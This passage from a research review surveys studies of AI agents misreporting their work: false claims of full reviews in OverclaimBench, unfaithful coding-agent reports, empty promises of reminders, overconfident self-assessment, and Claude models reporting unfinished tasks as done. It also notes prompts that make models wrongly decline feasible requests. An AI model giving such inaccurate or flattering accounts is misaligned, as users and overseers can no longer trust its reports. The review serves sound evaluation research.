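A reminder should help a model that has the fact but does not use it. In another version of the CORE-100 items, Li and colleagues added either a clause that stated the fact but not the answer, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", or an irrelevant clause about the couch's light grey cover. The reminder raised the rate of correct choices by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant clause did for Llama 4 Scout, 12 more for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 more for Qwen3-32B. The other seven models gained at most 7 points, and most of them had few misses left to correct. The reminder draws attention to the fact but also supplies it, so it cannot replace a knowledge check.

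Vaguer warnings are less reliable. Wu and colleagues retested the requests that models had recognised as impossible but gone along with. This time, they warned the models that the premise might be impossible and told them to say first whether it was feasible. Three models then properly turned down about 90% or more of these requests, but Claude Opus 4.6 turned down only 60.1%.

#### Two small studies of the car wash question

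Jo had more success with instructions that make a model state its goal. When told to set out the situation, task, action and result in its answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to drive in 17 of 20 trials, compared with six of 20 when the instructions gave the car's location instead.

The model's statement of the task was mainly about the car in all 17 correct answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. This suggests that the model had the fact and that writing down the goal led it to use it, although one question put to one model is weak evidence.

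In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) then tried the same ten lines of instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose to drive in all 100 trials of a confirmation run. The study did not include a run without the instructions, so the newer model might have done well without them.

The result changed when Jo put the four steps inside the instructions for InterviewMate, an interview-coaching app Jo develops. Those instructions are more than 60 lines long. The model chose to drive in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. A good result with a short prompt may not carry over to real use, so a tester should use the instructions the model will have there.

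Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to answer before it reasons. In one informal trial, the model first answered "Walk", then worked through the four steps and ended by telling the user to drive. But if late reasoning were the whole explanation, most wrong answers should have mentioned the need for the car further down. Jo's automatic search found a mention in none of the 20 answers with the profile that scored zero, and in seven of 20 with the other profile. The app also asks for answers of 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning.

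#### What happens to the gains in paired tests

Neither of Jo's studies included a version in which walking was the right answer. Wu and colleagues' tests of instructions have the same gap, because every request in their benchmark is impossible. When they told GLM-5.1 to check the physical conditions before answering, the share of requests it properly turned down rose from 25.9% to 57.4%. The model may have become better at spotting impossible requests, or more likely to reject any request.

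Li and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities because they scored each instruction on both halves of their pairs. They tested four models with three instructions: think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, and break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations produced an improvement that remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Six of the 12 estimated effects were negative.

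The instruction to list conditions made GPT-5.4 act on an absent fact 4.9 percentage points more often. It barely changed the model's results on the versions where the fact held, so a test using only those versions would make the instruction look harmless. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's misses were on presence questions, so the instruction seems to have done little for the problem it should have helped with.

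A more specific instruction did more harm. Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was missing. Its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 because the model began to act as if the hidden fact held when it did not. Its accuracy barely changed on the versions where the fact did hold, so an unpaired test using only those versions would have missed the harm.

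The instruction to list conditions had seemed to work on the 500-prompt test. The share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly on all ten tries rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the basic scenarios with a hidden fact, Llama 4 Scout's share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, so its gains came from other prompts.

These results are a good reason to distrust a prompting gain that nobody has tested on pairs, but they do not show that prompting cannot work. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of item in the 500-prompt test, so extra caution does not explain its gain there. CORE-100 also requires the answer on the first line, which could weaken an instruction to reason first, at least for a model that does no reasoning before it starts to write. Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each instruction, and they say they cannot tell which difference between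 the two tests caused the conflicting results.

### From choices to finished work

All of these studies test what a model chooses or how it responds to a request. None has the model judge whether its own finished work serves the user's purpose. A model that chooses to drive for the couch and walk for the lamp has used the relevant fact while answering, but it might still overlook a similar fact when reviewing a long document. A model that misses the fact at first might also catch it on a second look. CORE-100 leaves particularly little room for this, because the model must pick one of two options and gets no credit for asking a question or raising a doubt.

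A tester could instead build pairs from finished work. After checking that the model knows when guests need their invitations, the tester would have it lay out the 200 invitations for the reception on 3 May. The tester would then copy the session and give the printer's delivery date as 6 May in one copy and 6 April in the other. The file would be identical in both, so if the model called it useless only in the May version, the delivery date would be the likely reason.

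## Asking a model to judge its own output

Once a tester knows that an output is useless and that the model had the decisive fact, the obvious next step is to ask the model to assess the output. Almost all research on such self-assessments concerns technical success, such as whether code passes its tests. This research is still relevant to usefulness because it shows how much a model's assessment of its work depends on when and how someone asks for it.

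### Choices in how to ask

A tester can ask for the model's judgement before, during or after the work. Beforehand, the model can only judge how hard the task looks and whether the request makes sense. During the work it can judge its progress, but it can notice a defect in the finished output only afterwards.

A tester can ask either the session that did the work or a fresh one. The working session contains everything the model read and wrote, but a fresh session contains only what the tester pastes in, so it needs the user's original message as well as the output to judge usefulness. For example, a reviewer given only an invitation file could not tell that the printer will deliver the invitations three days late.

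A model can judge its output with a verdict, such as "acceptable", or with a probability. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) helped to establish the second approach. In it, models proposed an answer and then gave the probability that it was true. The tester learns more from a probability, because two outputs that both get "acceptable" may have ratings of 95% and 55%. The tester should also ask for the reason, since a model might give the late invitations a low rating because of their typeface.

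Finally, the evaluator can ask a neutral question or use adversarial review, which means telling the model to look for defects before it judges the work. The wording also determines what the model is judging. For the late invitations, the right answer to "Is this file correct?" is yes, but the right answer to "Will this file serve the user's purpose?" is no. Any such question suggests that there may be a problem, so a self-assessment can't show whether the model would have raised it unasked.

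### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well the ratings separate good outputs from bad ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good output has a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose a model rates two good outputs at 80% and 60%, and three bad ones at 70%, 50% and 40%. The good output has the higher rating in five of the six pairs of one good and one bad output, all except 60% against 70%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

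Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual success rates. To calculate the calibration error, the tester groups outputs with similar ratings, finds the gap between the average rating and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model rates six outputs at 90%, of which three are good, and four at 30%, of which one is good. The gaps are 40 and 5 percentage points:

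calibration error = 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26

A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If 35 of 100 outputs are good and the model rates every one at 35%, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical ratings don't separate the good outputs from the bad ones. Recognising useless work depends mainly on discrimination. A tester with past results can correct ratings that are always too high, but that correction can't fix ratings that are in the wrong order.

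### A comparison on 100 coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these choices on the same tasks. Agents running GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. A fresh instance of the same model, without access to the original session, then estimated the chance of success. This reviewer could read and search the code but not run it.

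There were four conditions:

- **Before the work:** the reviewer saw the task and the existing code.
- **During the work:** it saw the agent's record after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- **After the work:** it saw the task and the finished change, known as a patch.
- **Adversarial review:** it saw the same material as after the work, but had to look for bugs and gaps before giving an estimate.

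"Success" meant passing the benchmark's hidden tests, which measure technical success, not usefulness. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests in a related benchmark. A reviewer could therefore predict the test results perfectly and still approve many changes that maintainers would reject.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
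| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Average estimate** | | | |
| Before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Adversarial | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **AUROC (95% interval, where given)** | | | |
| Before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Adversarial | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |
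| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Before | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| After | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Adversarial | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

All three models were heavily overconfident. After doing the work, they predicted success more than twice as often as it occurred. Their errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

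The study is much less informative about discrimination. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the AUROC intervals are wide, and only one of the seven lies entirely above 0.5. For all three models, estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary reviews made afterwards, despite being based on less information, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

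Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task concerned a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the agent started, the reviewer gave it a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of an option in the underlying software. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. If this explanation is right, reviewers may also overrate useless work, since it can look flawless.

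#### Falling confidence during the work

Estimates fell as the agents worked. Between the 25% and 75% marks, the average dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which was below Claude's actual success rate.

The estimates fell about as much for attempts that went on to succeed as for those that failed. Claude's fell slightly further for successes (46 points) than for failures (38 points), and its AUROC declined from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini is a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. For the other two models, a falling estimate was poor evidence that anything had gone wrong.

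### What adversarial review changes

Adversarial review can find a defect that an ordinary review misses. One task asked for a fix to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, so that its search results would include a book's identifier from another site, Project Runeberg. The agent added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success because it matched the way OpenLibrary handled similar identifiers. The adversarial reviewer traced what happened after the fetch and found that the code assembling the response would still omit the identifier. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

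For another failed patch, however, the adversarial reviewer reported "minor concerns" and lowered the estimate only from 92% to 85%.

Across the 100 tasks, adversarial review lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and reduced the calibration error for every model. But when most attempts fail and estimates are too high, anything that lowers them will improve calibration. To find out whether the reviewers had become more perceptive or just gloomier, Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop for successful and failed patches:

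| Model | Drop for successful patches | Drop for failed patches | AUROC, ordinary to adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, adversarial review did little more than lower every estimate by about 12 points. Applying a statistical correction to the ordinary estimates gave a calibration error of 0.01, far lower than the 0.30 for adversarial review. The corrected estimates would still be of limited use, because the correction doesn't change their order and the AUROC was only 0.58.

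Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for failed patches than for successful ones, as they should if the reviewers were finding real defects. Adversarial review may have helped these models tell the two apart, but neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), and it cost roughly twice as much as an ordinary review.

The same check would work for usefulness. If an adversarial reviewer objects to the invitation file whether the printer delivers in April or in May, it has become more critical without getting better at recognising useless work.

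### The same session or a fresh one

Kaddour and colleagues always used a fresh instance. But an agent that reviews its work before handing it over usually does so in the same session, and there is some evidence that this makes it more lenient.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had GPT-5 write patches for software issues in one go and then rate their correctness. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when the model gave them in a fresh session, 0.92 when it gave them in its next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote the patch and the rating in a single response. The patches were the same in every condition. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for incorrect patches.

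The leniency seems to depend on the model having actually written the work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in a session edited to look as if Claude had written them, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. In a related test on insecure code, telling a model in a fresh session that it was the author typically moved its rating by less than half a point out of ten. A tester who pastes someone else's work into a session may therefore overestimate how well the model reviews its own.

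The comparison within each study is more informative than the comparison between the 0.99 and Kaddour and colleagues' much lower results. The studies used different tasks, and AUROC depends on how obvious the bad outputs are.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no clear advantage to having a model review its own work in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of its own code and writing, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error. The model scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that was not significant. Song had reported a significant benefit before excluding one run because its records might not have been unedited model output.

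The two studies may be compatible. Song's test used planted errors, so the model was not reviewing mistakes it had made itself. Song's fresh reviewer also received only the work, without the original request, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit of a fresh review.

Song also tried adding a reviewer from another company. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

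#### The self-correction blind spot

Models may also fail to correct an error in their own answer that they would correct in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by inserting the same error either into the model's unfinished answer or into the user's message. The blind spot is the share of corrections that the model loses when the error appears to be its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own answer ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

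Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% in 14 open-weight models that do not reason before answering. The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy when the model follows its own error rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to make the correction. In models that do reason first, the blind spot was small or negative.

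Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving the work to a fresh session may therefore catch only a few mistakes. In some of the remaining cases, the model may not have known the right answer.

#### Two opposite trends during the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also asked models for estimates during coding tasks. After every action, they asked ten models working on SWE-bench Verified to estimate their chance of success. All the models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall.

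The results may differ partly because Barkan and colleagues asked the model that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh instance to read the record. Wording may matter too, because Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to consider signs of confusion. The studies also used different models and tasks, so neither explanation is certain. Discrimination was significantly better after the work than at the first step for only four of Barkan and colleagues' ten models, which fits the finding that seeing the finished work helps less than one might expect.

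### Do models favour their own work?

A model that rates its own work above other models' work may be biased, or its work may be better. Researchers call the bias self-preference, and recent studies suggest that earlier studies overestimated it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where a judge preferred its own answer to a better one. Earlier studies counted these cases as self-preference. But a judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to tell which answer is better, in which case it is partly guessing. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer and measured how often the judge preferred the replacement.

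On one set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 percentage points more than for other models' inferior answers. Across repeats of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some bias remained for certain models, and most of the models tested are now old.

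*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on a creative task. Each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and all ten rated the selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made them. Seven models gave their own selections higher scores. The average preference for their own selections fell to almost zero (0.003 points) after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

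The judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt labelled it "your own selection" than when the label credited another language model, regardless of who had made it. Khullar and colleagues considered the effect of such labels negligible, but half a point on a ten-point scale is a similar size. A tester who wants a fair comparison should leave the labels out.

Kaddour and colleagues included a small check of self-preference, with 25 cases. The table shows the average estimates:

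| Judge | GPT-5.2-Codex's patches | Gemini 3 Pro's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

They read the top row as self-preference by GPT-5.2-Codex and the bottom row as the opposite by Gemini. A simpler reading is that both judges rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's, which is plausible because GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded more often, and that Gemini rated both models' patches about 20 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex did. The gaps between the two models' patches were 23 points with one judge and 19 with the other, so each judge would have favoured its own work by half the difference, or 2 points. On either reading, self-preference can't explain the overconfidence, since the judges were also too optimistic about each other's patches.

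Ranking outputs is one way to deal with generous judges, because a judge can give every output a high score but cannot rank them all first. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this for medical answers, comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give it.

### Inferring self-knowledge from choices

Barkan and colleagues tested whether the probabilities a model states are related to how it behaves. They offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each worth $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models estimated their chance of success on each contract and decided whether to accept it. Their decisions were roughly those of someone who believed the estimates, so the estimates seem to mean something. But they were too high, and many models accepted contracts they should have declined.

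Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids asking models for estimates, arguing that they are trained on so much human writing that they can produce convincing reports of introspection without introspecting. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximise the team's correct answers. A model that can tell which questions it would answer correctly should keep those.

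Ackerman compared these choices with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test. A model might also delegate because a question is long or on an obscure topic, so Ackerman controlled for such surface features. The remaining correlation did not exceed 0.3 for any of the 17 models, where 1 is perfect. Many models showed some self-knowledge, but it was weak and varied between question sets.

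In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and has to choose a different one, without seeing what it said before. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered. Some models changed their answers more often in this game than when told the earlier answer had been lost. For all of these except OpenAI's GPT models, at least one of the alternative explanations Ackerman tested could account for the result. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) takes a similar approach, scoring whether a model picks the right action in a game where the right action depends on what it and the other players know.

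Nobody seems to have built such a game for useless work, but it would be easy. After finishing the invitations, the agent could either send the file to the printer or return it to the user for a slightly lower score. An agent that returns the file only when delivery is in May has used the date without being asked to judge its work.

The tester would also have to measure how willing the agent is to return work at all. In the Delegate Game, some models rarely deferred even to a teammate who had answered every previous question correctly. A model like that could recognise that the invitations are useless and still send them to the printer.

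## Checking what a model reports when nobody asks

A self-assessment shows what a model can report about its work when asked, but most users never ask. They read the final report and decide whether to accept the work. A test of disclosure therefore has to record what the model discloses before anyone questions it.

A warning shows that the agent noticed the problem, but without one, we can't tell whether the agent missed it or noticed it but didn't report it. Existing studies of agents' reports mostly cover unfinished or failed work. They show how far users can trust those reports, but not how often agents disclose that finished work is useless.

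### Comparing a report with the agent's record

An agent's record is the log of its session, which contains the user's messages, each action the agent took and the result it got back. To check a report, the tester lists what the agent says it did or achieved and looks for the evidence in the log. If the work has a gap, the report can handle it in three ways:

| Code | Unfinished work: the agent checked 80 of 200 addresses | Useless work: the invitations will arrive three days late |
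|---|---|---|
| Admission | "I checked 80 of the 200 addresses." | "The file is ready, but the printer will deliver after the reception." |
| Omission | "The address list is ready." | "The file is ready for the printer." |
| False claim | "I checked all 200 addresses." | "The invitations will arrive in good time." |

The tester can count the address checks in the log. Before treating silence about the late invitations as a failure to disclose, the tester also needs to establish that the file is useless and check whether the model knew this.

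### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of coding to unfinished work. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The agent audits the security of a billing service, reviews the configuration of a company's servers, decides whether payments software is ready for release, checks 240 mathematical proofs, or plans a software team's work from 519 documents. The tasks are feasible, and the files fit in the context window of each of the eight proprietary models tested. Four open-weight models were also tested.

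Each of the twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. A program searched each log and counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agents' reports on those runs with the lists of unread files.

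| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Left the gap out | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Read something from every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |

Across all twelve models, the false claims and omissions together make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, and more than half for each model. Misleading reports make up about 55% of all 1,140 runs, including those in which the agent read something from every file.

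Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 stated that it had read all 221 files of the payments software, "not a sample", although it had never opened 46 of them. The only planted defect it missed was in one of those 46. In another run, though, the same model named 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

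Omissions are harder to classify because every statement in the report can be true. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software. It had, but compiling a module does not show the model its contents, and the model had read nothing from 85 of the modules. A user could easily take the sentence to mean that it had reviewed all 221.

The agents did get some prompting, because they were instructed to explain how they had scoped the review. This gave them an obvious place to admit a gap, but it may also have led some to make a claim, true or false, where they would otherwise have said nothing. The split between omissions and false claims could therefore differ when agents aren't asked to explain their scope.

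#### Missed defects

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file.

The difference in missed defects mostly reflects how much the agents read, not the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects (76.8%), partly because many admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to find. But an admission gives the user a reason to look further, which a false claim of a full review removes.

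Even when a model had read the relevant lines, it did not always report the defect. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof without mentioning the change. The model seems to have reconstructed the familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file, though Smyth and colleagues offer this only as an interpretation. If they are right, the model did not report the defect because it never noticed it, and training it to be more forthcoming would not help.

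#### More reading and fewer admissions

In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to hand parts of the review to subagents (agents that work under the first) or prohibited it. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600. But among incomplete reviews, the share with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

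Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. The overall rate of misleading reports also matters to users, and it fell from 46% of runs to about 31% because far fewer runs had gaps in coverage. When there was a gap, the agents were less likely to admit it, perhaps because the main agent relied on its subagents' accounts of what they had read.

#### How far the results carry

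The rates come from demanding tasks that Smyth and colleagues developed for this purpose. Simpler file collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the researchers used larger ones and spread the evidence across files. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

Smyth and colleagues had the judge code each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap, a distinction that does not affect the 80.4% figure. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still be making the same mistake every time.

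OverclaimBench deliberately makes no assumption about what the agent intended or noticed. A false claim contradicts the agent's own log, but the agent may have written it without consulting the log. The results therefore show that the agent's reports are unreliable, but not that it knew they were wrong.

### Reports in real software work

Since OverclaimBench uses artificial tasks, its rates might not apply to ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They call a claim about the work "unfaithful" if the records contradict it or do not support it, whereas overclaiming requires a contradiction.

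To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, the researchers selected 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where possible. Of the 435 reports that qualified, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels. The true rate could be higher, because claims were not counted as unfaithful when the records were inconclusive. The figure also includes small errors, so it does not mean that 37% of the work was bad.

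A separate part of the study classified 339 unfaithful claims by type. A claim could belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent announced that all changes were in place, but some of the page's controls still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
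| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without evidence that singled it out |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said a fix was in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |

Overstated success is the category closest to useless work, because the agent has often done real work that does not achieve what the user wanted. In one case, a developer asked an agent to fix a program that kept giving errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before the program looks for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors.

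When the developer objected, the agent went back to the routine and found that it discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but the change achieved nothing. This is failed work rather than useless work, since the developer had asked for a repair and a restart was enough to show that the repair had not worked. Nothing in the case suggests that the agent knew about the fault when it wrote its report. It seems to have found the fault only because the developer objected.

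#### The bias in admitted errors

The database case and the 339 classified claims come from a selected group of errors. Yang and colleagues started with cases that other researchers had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, then kept those in which a user challenged the claim and the agent admitted the error or corrected it. This is a sensible way to find clear examples, because the challenge identifies the disputed claim and the admission supports the user's objection.

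But an error gets into such a collection only if the user notices it and the agent concedes it. Users readily notice overstated success when a program still crashes, but they are less likely to notice that an agent has named the wrong cause for a problem it did fix. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful reporting. The collection also cannot show how often agents admit errors when challenged, because Yang and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent did not admit the error.

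This bias could be severe for useless work. The client in the tax example might not learn about the missed deadline until after selling her flat, long after the conversation ended. A study that relied on her complaining would miss the case. The 37.24% figure avoids this bias because those reports came from randomly drawn sessions, whether or not anyone had complained. It has a narrower limitation, because the developers in SWE-chat had all chosen to log and publish their sessions and may not be typical users.

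### When the report matches the record but is wrong

Comparing a report with the agent's log can't catch every wrong report, because the log may contain false information. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that operate websites. They ran 519 tasks on copies of seven sites, once normally and once with a change that a competent user could detect and work around, such as a slow connection or a misleading success message. They scored each run on what the site had stored.

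In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an online order. The altered site replied that the request had succeeded but did not record the return. The agent declared the task finished without checking the order's status. On the normal site, it completed the same task correctly.

An agent that trusts such a message can write a report that matches everything in its log and would pass a check for overclaiming. The agent does not know the decisive fact, but it could learn it by reloading the page. To catch this error, the tester has to compare the report with the actual result.

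The changes lowered the pass rates of six agents by 22.9 percentage points on average. Of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified for these agents, 75% were "belief failures", in which the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. On the altered sites, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. Declaring a run finished is not quite the same as claiming success. Four of the six agents ended nearly every run this way, so users could learn almost nothing from the declaration.

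Forged success messages were only slightly more harmful than the average change to a site. Agents failed 70% of the runs that contained them, compared with about 67% of all runs on the altered sites and about 44% on the normal ones. Comparing the same tasks with and without a change gives better evidence that agents fail to check their work. On tasks where recovery mainly required checking the result, the six agents' pass rates fell by 25 to 39 percentage points when the site was altered.

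People coped better with the changes. On a subset of 140 tasks, their pass rate fell by 10 points on the first attempt, from 76.4% to 66.4%, and by 5.7 points when they repeated the task. The changes mainly meant they needed more time and clicks. So the tasks were fair, although people did not always avoid the traps either.

### Promises the assistant cannot keep

A report can also mislead the user about the future. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant to remind them of something tomorrow, and it replies "I'll remind you at 9 am". If the assistant runs only when the user writes to it, no reminder will come. The reply sounds like what the user wanted, but it is worse than useless because the user may rely on it instead of setting an alarm.

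In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how often assistants do this. They wrote or collected 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder, a call from a colleague or a preference to remember next time. They gave them to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the basic setup, the models had no tools and no information about when they would run.

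In that setup, 45.9% of the replies failed. In 37.2% of replies, the model promised something it could not do, and in another 8.7% it claimed to have done it already, as in "Done! I've set a reminder". GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed 4.4% of the time and mostly told users it could not do what they asked. It also judged all the replies in the study, including its own.

These failures might show only that the small models did not know how they were running. Tang and colleagues therefore repeated the test after telling the models that they run only when the user writes, cannot act between messages and do not remember past conversations. Failures fell to 25.0% of replies, so missing information explains much of the problem. In the remaining failures, the models had this information and still made an empty promise or a false claim. Of the studies of model reports described here, this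 one comes closest to testing whether a model discloses that its own output is useless.

The study also varied the tools, so it resembles a test with paired items. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is useless from an assistant with no scheduler but useful from one that has just used a scheduler to set the reminder. When the models had a scheduler, 14.8% of replies failed, and telling the models how they were running made no difference. Some replies still promised a reminder without setting one.

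A stronger instruction told the models never to promise an action they had not scheduled. It cut failures by about 41 percentage points when no tools were available. When the models had a scheduler, it cut failures by only about 4 points, and the share of feasible requests they wrongly declined rose by about 9 points. Some of the apparent gain in honesty therefore came from a general reluctance to agree.

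The 45.9% figure is probably too high. When Tang and colleagues compared their automatic checker with human labels, it caught most of the failures but also flagged some replies that people read as refusals or requests for more detail. Counting all of those disagreements in the models' favour would lower the rate to 31.5%. The rate also depends on the requests used. About half came from templates, and these produced failures about twice as often as requests from real voice commands (51.7% against 26.2%, averaged over two versions of the assistant).

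### Admitting a gap only when asked

None of these results shows directly whether silent agents had noticed the problem. The most suggestive observation comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the harder parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then reported that they had finished. But if he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model typically said at once that it had not.

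Greenblatt gives no counts, and he notes that he uses these models in unusual ways, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on very difficult tasks. The observation concerns unfinished work, but the same pattern could occur with useless work. If it does, a simple question would elicit warnings that the agent did not volunteer.

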